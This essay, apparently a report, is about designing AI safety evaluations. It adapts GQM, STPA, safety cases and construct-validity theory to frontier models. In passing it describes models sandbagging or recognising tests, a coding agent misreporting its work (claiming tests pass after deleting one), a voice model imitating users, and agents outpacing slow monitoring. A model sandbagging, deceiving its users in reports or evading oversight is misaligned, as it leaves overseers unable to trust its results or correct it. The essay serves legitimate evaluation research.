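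A low score on a test for a dangerous capability doesn't establish that the model lacks it. The model may have refused the questions or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). As models improve, developers also find it harder to argue that an ability is missing. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concluded that the company could not rule out a Critical level of capability in Astra. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI stated that Astra had reached that level.

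One way to handle a goal that something never happens is to replace "never" with a claim about how likely it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company is unaware of is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four weaker claims, each of which Anthropic rates as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the report's limitations.

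If a goal concerns frequent, observable behaviour, an evaluator can state it more exactly, with a maximum rate, a set of situations and a level of confidence. For example, about 3,000 trials without a false report could support the goal "fewer than one false report in 1,000 ordinary coding tasks, with 95% confidence". This goal is weaker than "the agent never lies", and a developer that adopts it should say so.

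### Goals that weigh one value against another

Some goals require weighing several things against each other. Anthropic aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", and its risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Its commitment used to be a limit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

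Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while less careful ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become more dangerous. The change makes the evaluator's job harder. Checking a limit requires an estimate of only the risk from the company's own models, while checking a balance also requires estimates of their benefits, and perhaps of the risks from competitors' models, and a way to compare them all.

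The phrase "benefits exceed costs" does not specify how to weigh unsafe answers against needless refusals. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones, while model B gives unsafe answers to 4% and refuses 2%. If one percentage point of unsafe answers is as bad as w points of needless refusals, the total harm is 2w + 10 for A and 4w + 2 for B, so A is better only if w is greater than 4. Tests can supply the four percentages, but someone has to choose w.

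Instead of choosing w, the developer could set a limit on unsafe answers, say 3%, and pick the model that refuses least among those that meet it. This rule selects A. Setting the limit is still a value judgment, but an outsider can see the 3% and object to it.

### Goals whose wording changes

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions changed what a test result would mean. Until October 2024, a model that reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic then turned this threshold into a checkpoint, at which the same ability would lead to more testing and faster preparation. Later revisions changed which attackers Anthropic's security had to withstand, as well as the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. The company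 admits that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to their interests. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and would be handled through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The move also changes what evaluators have to measure. A persuasion threshold requires testing how persuasive a model can be, while a rule against using it for political campaigns requires checking what people do with it.

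Safety goals are often revised for good reasons, including problems found in testing. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind observed that evaluations can expose ambiguities in a safety policy and lead the company to update it, after which it may need new evaluations to check compliance. V-GQM also includes this kind of revision.

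A developer may relax a goal because it has failed to meet it. Anthropic says it will try not to do this with its roadmap, and publishes a list of changes with each version of its policy. Evaluators can help by recording the version of the goal next to each score. When the wording changes, evaluators who have kept the transcripts can also rescore old results under the new wording, so that a change in the goal doesn't look like a change in the model.

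### How much to leave open

Anthropic tried precise wording in its first policy and later moved away from it. The policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic found that this schedule pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their tests. The policy also required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the next threshold. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not have predicted it with confidence. Staff also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with ones they considered stronger. On one reading, the policy required them to amend it first, so the replacement may have breached it.

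Cases like these support wording a safety goal without naming a specific test. A fixed test can miss a new danger or raise false alarms, and the best tests change faster than a board can approve them. Weidinger and colleagues add that benchmarks stay useful for only a limited time, partly because their questions end up in training data. Anthropic now asks for "a strong case for safety" and lets whoever makes the case choose the form of the evidence.

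The drawback is that a developer can always find some evidence to call strong. Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework includes little about evaluations or the level of assurance that OpenAI needs, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Jackson's objection to OpenAI setting its own standard is stronger when that standard is also vague.

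One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its previous rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of research. The word "expect" allowed Anthropic to act before any test gave a clear result, as a cautious company should want to. But it also means that no published score could have shown outsiders whether the threshold had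 been met, and a less cautious company could use the same discretion to delay acting.

Developers can avoid much of this disagreement by defining the goal precisely and leaving the choice of tests open. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons doesn't specify a test, but it does specify whose abilities matter and suggests a baseline. Evaluators can replace an outdated test without changing either. If Anthropic had also given its threshold for known weapons a baseline, it would have lost very little flexibility, and two evaluators who disagreed about a model would at least have been comparing it to the same baseline.

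The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides the work in a similar way. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what their models can do, but lets them choose the levels. It also sets standards for the quality of the evidence. Evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducible results. Weidinger and colleagues describe internal validity as whether the measurements are accurate, and external validity as whether the results hold in other settings. Evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities as effectively as a realistic attacker could, and independent outside evaluators should normally take part. A developer could meet all these standards and still have a goal that doesn't specify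 the baseline.

### An illustrative example: an honest coding agent

As an illustration, suppose that a developer wants its AI coding agent to be honest about its own work. The agent receives a task, edits and runs code for an hour, and then writes the user a report. "The agent should be honest about its work" is a safety goal. A measurement goal might read as follows:

> The goal is to decide whether the version of the coding agent that the developer plans to release should replace the current version. The evaluation compares how truthfully the two versions' final reports on the same tasks describe what the agent did, what it checked and what it left undone. Reviewers outside the team that trained the agent judge the reports from the viewpoint of a user who relies on them without reading the code. The tasks come from ordinary software projects, with the product's normal tools and safeguards,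 and include some that the agent cannot complete.

The object is the final report, as in OpenAI's Coding Deception test. This excludes code comments and messages the agent sends while it works, though both may also mislead people. The purpose is to choose between two versions, so the goal needs a comparison. GQM's template has no separate place for a comparison, which may be why it is easy to forget. Here it is part of the quality focus.

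The viewpoint in the goal includes both a reader and a judge. The reader is a user who sees only the report. An engineer who had followed every command might find a report accurate even if it led that user to wrongly believe that the agent had run all the tests. The judges are people who have less to lose from a bad result. The environment includes impossible tasks because an agent can falsely claim to have finished only when it hasn't. If all the tasks were easy, a dishonest agent and an honest one could get the same score.

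The goal does not require the reports to be useful. An agent could satisfy it with a twenty-page report that nobody would read, listing every command it ran and every doubt about the result. A developer that cares about usefulness needs a second measurement goal for it, and a rule for what to do when the two goals conflict.

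## Splitting a goal into questions that tests can answer

A measurement goal specifies what to compare and for whom, but evaluators can't directly test "how truthfully" a coding agent reports or whether a model can "significantly help" a novice. They have to break these phrases into smaller questions. In GQM, the questions come from interviews with developers, who have seen many software faults. Nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes, so evaluators need other ways to find the questions. The table lists four, most of them borrowed from security and safety engineering.

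| Method | Input | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A source of harm, such as an attacker, and the harm itself | List the steps between the two and find those where a model could make a difference | A question about each of those steps |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses that the people affected would not accept | Identify hazards, map who controls what, ask how each command could be unsafe, look for causes | Constraints on the system, and scenarios in which they fail |
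| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Break the claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one | An argument that connects each test result to the claim |
| Objective-first procedure | An organisation's reason for testing | State the objective, define what to measure, choose the tests | A test plan with written reasons |

### Tracing a path from the model to the harm

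A threat model describes step by step how someone could use an AI model's output to cause harm. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the steps might be planning, getting materials, laboratory work and release. The evaluator asks where most people would fail without AI, and whether the model helps them there. OpenAI used this reasoning for TroubleshootingBench, taking laboratory work as the step where novices are likely to fail.

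The hardest step deserves the most attention because help with it can raise the overall chance of success the most. If every step has to succeed, the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose these are 0.8 for planning, 0.5 for materials, 0.1 for laboratory work and 0.5 for release, which makes 2% overall. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises the total only to 2.5%, while one that raises the chance for laboratory work to 0.4 raises it to 8%. An evaluator would therefore learn little about the danger from a test of planning, even if planning is what the model does best. But the evaluator has to be right about which step is hardest. If novices actually fail because they can't get materials, even a very good test of laboratory skill measures the wrong thing.

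Real estimates of this kind need data, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out is available in cybersecurity in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, provides a standard way to divide an attack into steps, and analysts can draw on decades of reports about real attacks. They find nothing comparable for loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. There is no agreed list of steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply the probabilities. Loss of control might also happen gradually, without any event that analysts could identify as the start of the path.

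### Hazard analysis with STPA

STPA is a safety engineering method, widely used in aviation, for finding out how a complex system could become unsafe. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, while STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the state of a system and its surroundings can lead to a loss even when every component in a control loop works properly.

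Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. For every command, the analysts ask whether a hazard could arise if the controller

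- doesn't give the command,
- gives it when it is harmful or wrong,
- gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or
- keeps it up for too long or too short a time.

Finally, they look for scenarios that would cause each of these unsafe commands.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. One loss they listed is that people lose control of the company's infrastructure or code. A hazard that could lead to this loss is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. The analysts then considered the command to stop a running agent. The safety team might give it too late, after the agent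 has produced something harmful. This could happen because a warning takes too long to reach the team, or because the team gets the warning in time but has to wait for the company's decision procedure.

This chain leads an evaluator to ask whether the company can stop the agent before it does serious damage, a question that studying the model alone would probably not suggest. In the public material that Carlucci and colleagues used, monitoring could lag by 30 minutes, long enough for an agent issuing one command every ten seconds to issue 180. They suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention and the share of agent activity that the monitoring covers. No benchmark can measure either, because both describe the company rather than the model.

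Some of the questions are about who is responsible for an action. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to search developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws for actions that no one in particular was required to take. They found four, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model. A company may well have assigned these actions to someone without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't check.

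There is little evidence on how well STPA works for AI, since AI companies have hardly tried it. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Outside AI safety, Google piloted STPA on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but Google made that judgment in hindsight, and we don't know what the same engineers would have found in the same time with another method.

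The results of STPA also depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. In their view, the method's advantage is that others can inspect the analyst's judgments, though it doesn't remove the need for them.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

A developer making a safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rather than from what could go wrong, and works out what would have to be true for the claim to hold. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer argues that a model isn't capable of causing some kind of serious harm. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies risk models, which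 are much the same as threat models, derives proxy tasks from them, defines the conditions for testing the model on these tasks, and connects the results to the main claim.

The core of the argument is that if the model could carry out the attack, it could also do the proxy task, and since it can't do the proxy task, it can't carry out the attack. The table lists, in simplified form, what a developer using the template would need to establish.

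| Sub-claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The risk models cover every serious way the model could add to the danger | Judgment |
| A model that could carry out the attack could also do the proxy tasks | Mostly judgment, by people who know how such attacks work |
| The tests bring out the best the model can do | Partly tests, since evaluators can try better prompts and tools and see whether scores rise; partly judgment that nobody will find a much better method and that the model isn't sandbagging |
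| The model fails the proxy tasks | Tests |
| The risk that remains is acceptable | Judgment, including about values |

The argument needs all five sub-claims, and only one of them rests entirely on test results. If each has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, if they are independent, and could be as high as 50% if they are not. By contrast, Anthropic's argument about misalignment uses four weaker claims that each support the conclusion separately, so if one fails, the others still support it. A developer that reports a low score and calls the model safe makes the same five assumptions as the safety case without writing them down, so the number of assumptions is not a fault of the safety case.

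The second row of the table is easy to get wrong. The proxy task has to be no harder than the attack. Suppose the test requires the model to break into a network alone, but the real attacker would be a skilled person who uses the model for the tedious parts. The model might fail the test and still be very useful to the attacker.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. OpenAI, for example, could no longer make one about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the developer has to base its argument on safeguards or on how the model tends to behave, which requires different tests.

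### Procedures that start from the objective

Standards bodies begin with the evaluator's reason for testing. In the first part of NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, evaluators decide what the evaluation is for (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that suit that purpose (Practice 1.2). The purpose also affects which results matter. The draft says high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", in which case an average score is the wrong measure.

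The Princeton University comment on the draft gives an example of how agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always fail on the same 30%, or it might fail unpredictably on different tasks each time. If every task is run five times, the predictable agent succeeds all five times on 70% of the tasks. An unpredictable agent with a 0.7 chance of success on every task does so on only 0.7^5 of them, or about 17%. A user could avoid giving the predictable agent the tasks it can't do, but couldn't avoid the unpredictable agent's failures this way.

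The Princeton researchers therefore divided reliability into four questions. Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? Does it cope with reworded instructions and technical faults? Can it tell when it is likely to fail? How bad are its failures? They answered these with 12 metrics, testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

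*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2. It recommends that evaluators say why they are testing, define what they want to measure and what they are leaving out, and then check that the test measures what they intended. If what they want to measure has several parts, they should measure each part separately. If a benchmark is only related to the objective, they should use threat models and expert knowledge to support the connection. An objective-first procedure therefore often needs a threat model and doesn't replace one.

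The same guidance warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Looking for questions that tests can answer creates a similar temptation, so it makes sense to keep the unanswerable questions on the list, as ABB did in its GQM study.

NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. In November 2026, it asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. It had published a broader draft in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is meant for any kind of AI system and has no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

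*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in NIST's framework. An organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organize"), decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), carries out the tests ("apply and measure"), and interprets the results for whoever has to make a decision ("synthesize and interrogate"). A Goal Question Metric (GQM) programme follows nearly the same sequence.

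The framework uses different vocabulary, however. It produces an assessment called a TEVV-Athlon, in which Events and Tools test the AI system and produce data on Blocks. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". For a coding agent, a Block might be honest reporting. An Event might be a set of programming tasks, some of them impossible, and a Tool might be a program that compares the agent's report with a log of its commands.

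A Block plays roughly the role of a question in GQM, but it is only the name of an area. An organisation could collect a great deal of data under "Honest reporting" without knowing what the data should settle. A question such as "How often does the agent claim to have run a test that it didn't run?" makes clear what would count as an answer. GQM is stricter about this, and an organisation that uses the NIST framework could easily copy it by writing at least one question under each Block.

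Events add a step between questions and metrics that GQM lacks. A software team can do without this step because faults and delays happen during ordinary work, and the team only has to record them. An AI evaluator usually has to set up the situation in which a model might misbehave. Two evaluators can ask the same question, use the same metric and still get opposite answers because they set up different situations, much as OpenAI and the AI Security Institute did with Astra.

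### Hazards that nobody thought of

One of the four questions Marks would want answered before relying on an evaluation is "What didn't we test?" All four methods have trouble answering it, because each produces a kind of tree, with the goal at the top and tests at the bottom, that contains only what its creators put there. If the listed hazards carry risks r₁ to rₙ and the unlisted ones carry a risk u, the total is at most r₁ + … + rₙ + u. Tests can show that the listed risks are small, but they don't measure u, so a developer that treats the sum of its test results as its total risk is assuming that u is zero.

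Defenders of STPA can partly answer this objection by pointing out that its four prompts make analysts consider possibilities they would otherwise skip. A diagram with 20 commands gives them 80 cases to go through, including ones that look unlikely. But the prompts apply only to commands in the diagram, and analysts still need a way to list the hazards. Mylius suggests threat modelling, which again relies on their imagination.

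*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives an example of something missing from the diagram. Analysts now use language models to help carry out STPA, but they normally leave these tools out of the analysis. Applying STPA to such a tool revealed new hazards. For instance, the tool could email a report that still had unresolved validation errors, or someone could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis. The same method found these hazards once the system boundary included the tool, but STPA has no criterion for deciding when the boundary is wide enough.

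A better reply is to let people explore a system without a fixed list of questions, then add what they find to the tree. OpenAI did this in 2024 with GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to the model and asked them to explore its abilities, look for new risks, and attack its safeguards. During testing, the model on rare occasions imitated the voice of the person it was talking to. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and carries on in a voice like the red-teamer's.

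OpenAI already knew that criminals could use synthetic voices for fraud. But a threat model that begins with a fraudster would not lead an evaluator to this behaviour, because nobody had asked for the imitation. Once the hazard was known, the rest of the tree was easy to build. The constraint is that the model may speak only in approved voices, and the question is how reliably the system catches departures from them. OpenAI used a classifier to check the model's voice as it spoke, and reported that the classifier caught every meaningful departure in internal tests. The red-teamers' findings led OpenAI to create several other quantitative evaluations.

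One success doesn't show how much the explorers missed. The Good–Turing estimate, from statistics, can give a rough idea. If explorers report N findings and f types appear only once, the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is about f/N. With 200 findings and 12 types that appeared once, the chance is about 6%. If most types appeared only once, it would be far too early to stop. The estimate applies only to further exploration by similar people with similar time and tools. It can't cover a hazard that takes months to develop, which a red-teamer with a week's access wouldn't see. Carlucci and colleagues describe one in which permission exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that seem useless, and review requirements stay the same while the agent writes more and more code.

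Feedback can remove branches as well as add them. Carlucci and colleagues dropped a scenario in which an agent leaks data through side effects of its work, because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. They reported the omission and the reason for it, which is good practice because someone who analyses a company without those safeguards will know to put the scenario back.

### An illustrative example: questions about an honest coding agent

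To continue the illustration, the developer now needs questions for its measurement goal, which compares the truthfulness of two versions of its coding agent. The evaluators borrow STPA's prompts and apply them to the act of telling the user something. The agent might say nothing about a problem, say something false, or mention a failure so late in a long report that the user has already stopped reading. They settle on four questions, which they will ask about both versions:

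1. When the report says that the agent did or checked something, how often is this true?
2. When the agent skipped a step or a check failed, how often does the report say so?
3. When the agent couldn't complete the task, how often does the report make this clear near the beginning?
4. How often does a user who has read only the report believe something false about the work?

An agent that says very little could do well on question 1 but would do poorly on question 2. Question 4 covers reports that mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, "All the tests pass" is true but misleading if the agent deleted the test that failed. Answering question 4 requires readers, or a good substitute for them, while a log of the agent's actions is enough to answer much of the rest.

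The tree omits at least one question, which is whether the report makes a colleague who reviews the code less likely to find its faults. Carlucci and colleagues describe how it could: a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging it independently. This could happen even if the reviewer is careful and the explanation is completely honest. The evaluators overlooked the question because they wrote their measurement goal from the viewpoint of a user who never reads the code. To include it, they would have to change the goal or write a second one.

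Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe any reviewers, so the developer would first want to know whether the effect is real. It could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty code, show the agent's report to only one group, and compare how many faults each group finds.

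## Defining the construct and choosing the tasks

The developer in the illustration has four questions about its coding agent. GQM would go straight from these questions to a metric for each. In an example from *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*, a company wants to know whether a coding standard is effective, so it asks whether programmers who follow the standard are more productive and write better code. Productivity is defined as effort divided by the size of the product, and quality can be defined as the number of errors found. Both definitions are already formulas, and both can mislead. If two programmers build the same feature in the same time, the one who uses twice as many lines looks twice as productive. Code that nobody has examined gets a perfect quality score because no errors have been found in it.

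To object to these metrics, someone needs an idea of productivity or quality that doesn't come from the formula. Briand and colleagues observe that software engineers often lack such an idea because they haven't properly defined the attribute they want to measure.

### The level that GQM skips

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI face the same problem as social scientists, who have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. They adapt Adcock and Collier's four-level framework from political science. The table shows the levels using the paper's example of text that demeans social groups, and the last column gives the nearest equivalent in GQM.

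| Level | What it is | Example | Nearest equivalent in GQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | Any text that demeans any social group | A word in the question, such as "quality" |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Text that likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases | None |
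| Measurement instrument | The procedures that produce the numbers | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts | The metric and the collection forms |
| Measurements | The numbers | How many such passages each output contains | The collected data |

GQM has no required step at the second level. The abstraction sheet is close to one, but it lists what the developers would count, which belongs to the third level. GQM/MEDEA comes closer because analysts write down the mathematical properties a measure should have before they choose one.

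Without the second level, the written definition, people can't tell what they are disagreeing about. Suppose someone objects that a model's score for demeaning text is too low. The annotators may have missed some passages, in which case training them better would help. Or the definition may be too narrow. Wallach and colleagues learned that their own definition had left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational", so annotators would not have counted it however well they were trained. A written definition also lets people who can't follow the scoring code join the argument, including members of the groups concerned.

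StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, show what can happen when designers don't define a construct precisely. According to Wallach and colleagues, the designers described stereotypes only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build the tests had to decide for themselves what counted, including whether a true generalisation did. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a CrowS-Pairs item which says that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. A model's preference for this sentence may reflect factual knowledge rather than stereotyping.

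Even a concept that sounds technical has to be defined before it can be measured. For privacy and copyright reasons, developers worry about models reproducing their training data word for word. To measure how often this happens, evaluators have to decide whether a copied passage counts at 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or only at 50, and whether a translation counts at all. The measured rate for the same model changes with these choices.

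### What psychologists mean by construct validity

The term "construct validity" comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before releasing a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains the idea with an imaginary test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

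Cronbach and Meehl then add that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, the last two correlations should have been larger. It takes the whole pattern of correlations, not any single one, to make the case that the test measures anxiety.

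AI evaluators must choose between a modest and an ambitious claim about what a score measures. OpenAI can interpret its Coding Deception score as how often the model's final messages mislead users on the tested tasks, which needs little justification. To interpret it as how honest the model is, OpenAI also needs evidence from other situations.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not another. Shepard (2016) likewise holds that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. This fits well with GQM, where the purpose is part of the goal.

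Messick also names two ways a test can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the construct. An honesty test that examines only final reports has this fault if the agent also misleads people while it works. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something other than the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when a science exam is full of difficult prose, or too easy, as when some students have already seen the passage they must interpret. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on a cybersecurity benchmark because something irrelevant to the construct may have made the test too easy.

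### Kinds of evidence

Researchers still speak of several kinds of validity, though following Messick it is better to treat them as kinds of evidence for one conclusion. A test has face validity if it looks reasonable to the people who examine it. For example, a colleague reading the definition of demeaning text might notice at once that it doesn't mention slurs. This check takes little effort but is subjective, and Wallach and colleagues advise evaluators to supplement it.

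Content validity requires the tasks to cover the important parts of the construct and nothing outside it. The sentence about Afghanistan is outside the construct. A test of harmful help that contains only openly harmful requests also lacks content validity, because it leaves out important parts of the construct.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct or a similar one. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both of OpenAI's indicators of honesty, which is mildly encouraging, but two unrelated tests would also put two models in the same order half the time. The evidence would be much stronger if the two indicators ranked twenty models similarly.

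A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with measures of something different. Some mathematics benchmarks lack it. Wallach and colleagues report that scores on these benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. PropensityBench is a more favourable example, because its safety scores have a low correlation with general ability.

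A metric has criterion validity when it agrees with an outcome or judgment that people already accept as the standard. A developer that wants to replace expert graders with a language model can have both grade the same transcripts. It can also check whether a model's rate of false reports before release predicts the rate that users find afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl call the first kind of study concurrent and the second predictive. Evaluators can use statistical tests to judge how strong the agreement is.

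A criterion may be no better than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Rejecting a test because it disagreed with that rating would be odd. A measure can even become more trusted than its criterion. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but it was so much more consistent that nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. Automated graders might one day become more trusted than human reviewers in the same way, but they would first have to give more regular results that fit a good theory. Evaluators of honesty or harmfulness mostly lack such a theory.

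### Evidence-centred benchmark design

Educational testers also have to infer abilities they cannot see, and they have a method for this called evidence-centred design. Liu and colleagues adapted it for language-model benchmarks. Designers first state which models they want to test, who will use the results and how those users should interpret them. They then work through five modules. The table pairs each module with a problem that Liu and colleagues found in one of three well-known benchmarks: BoolQ (a set of real yes-or-no queries) and the larger collections SuperGLUE and HELM.

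| Module | What the designers decide | A problem in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What to measure | SuperGLUE treats causal reasoning as part of "general language understanding" without explaining the connection |
| Content | Which test items could reveal it | HELM reuses BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, among other things, though nobody wrote them for that |
| Adaptation | How to instruct or prepare each model | BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave this to the user, so two scores may not be comparable |
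| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | HELM uses at most 1,000 items per dataset but doesn't describe how it selects them |
| Evidence | How to score each answer and combine the scores | HELM compares mentions of demographic groups with equal shares but doesn't explain why equal shares are the right standard |

For every module, the designers must describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. GQM's written rationale covers the description and the justification but not the evidence, which can be a study in which experts judge whether the items bring out the capability, or a comparison of automatic scores with human ones. The capability module also supplies the missing definition by requiring designers to say what they mean by a capability before they write or borrow any items.

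The designers of the three benchmarks described many of their choices but seldom justified them. When they did justify a metric, they often said only that it was standard or that earlier work had used it. They rarely gathered evidence of validity. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so some justifications may exist elsewhere. The researchers also haven't shown that their method leads to better benchmarks, and they acknowledge that it could be expensive or turn into a box-ticking exercise.

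### Metrics that look direct

A simple count may seem to need no defence, unlike a measure of a vague idea such as bias. The software standard IEEE 1061 took roughly this view. It presumed that "direct" metrics, which don't depend on a measure of any other attribute, were valid, and it used them to validate other metrics. Its example was mean time to failure as a direct metric of reliability.

Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, took this example apart word by word:

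- **Mean.** A word processor might rarely fail for a professional secretary and often fail for an occasional typist. The average describes neither of them.
- **Time.** Suppose the program fails after two weeks. For someone who uses it ten minutes a day, that is 140 minutes of use. For someone who runs it day and night, it is 336 hours.
- **To.** The time to the first failure and the time between failures can differ greatly if users learn to avoid a program's quirks.
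- **Failure.** A crash is a failure, but a missing comma in a help message might not be. In one word processor from 1981, the command "LS" scrolled by sentences, while "DS" deleted the whole screen with no way to undo it. Users who expected it to delete a sentence could lose hours of work, yet the program was doing exactly what its manual described.

Kaner and Bond conclude that all metrics need validation, including the supposedly direct ones. The refusal rate is a good candidate for validation because evaluators have to decide, for example, whether a model has refused if it lectures the user and then answers anyway.

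They also propose ten questions to ask about any metric. The right-hand column applies these questions to the number of bugs a software tester finds, used as a measure of how good the tester is. It mostly follows their analysis.

| Question | Bug counts as a measure of a tester |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the purpose of the measure? | Judging staff, sometimes for bonuses or promotion, so the stakes are high |
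| 2. What is its scope? | One team or several; a wider scope brings in more outside influences |
| 3. What attribute is it meant to measure? | The tester's quality, which includes skill, diligence, courage and credibility |
| 4. What is the attribute's natural scale? | Unknown |
| 5. How much does the attribute naturally vary? | Unknown, but human performance always varies |
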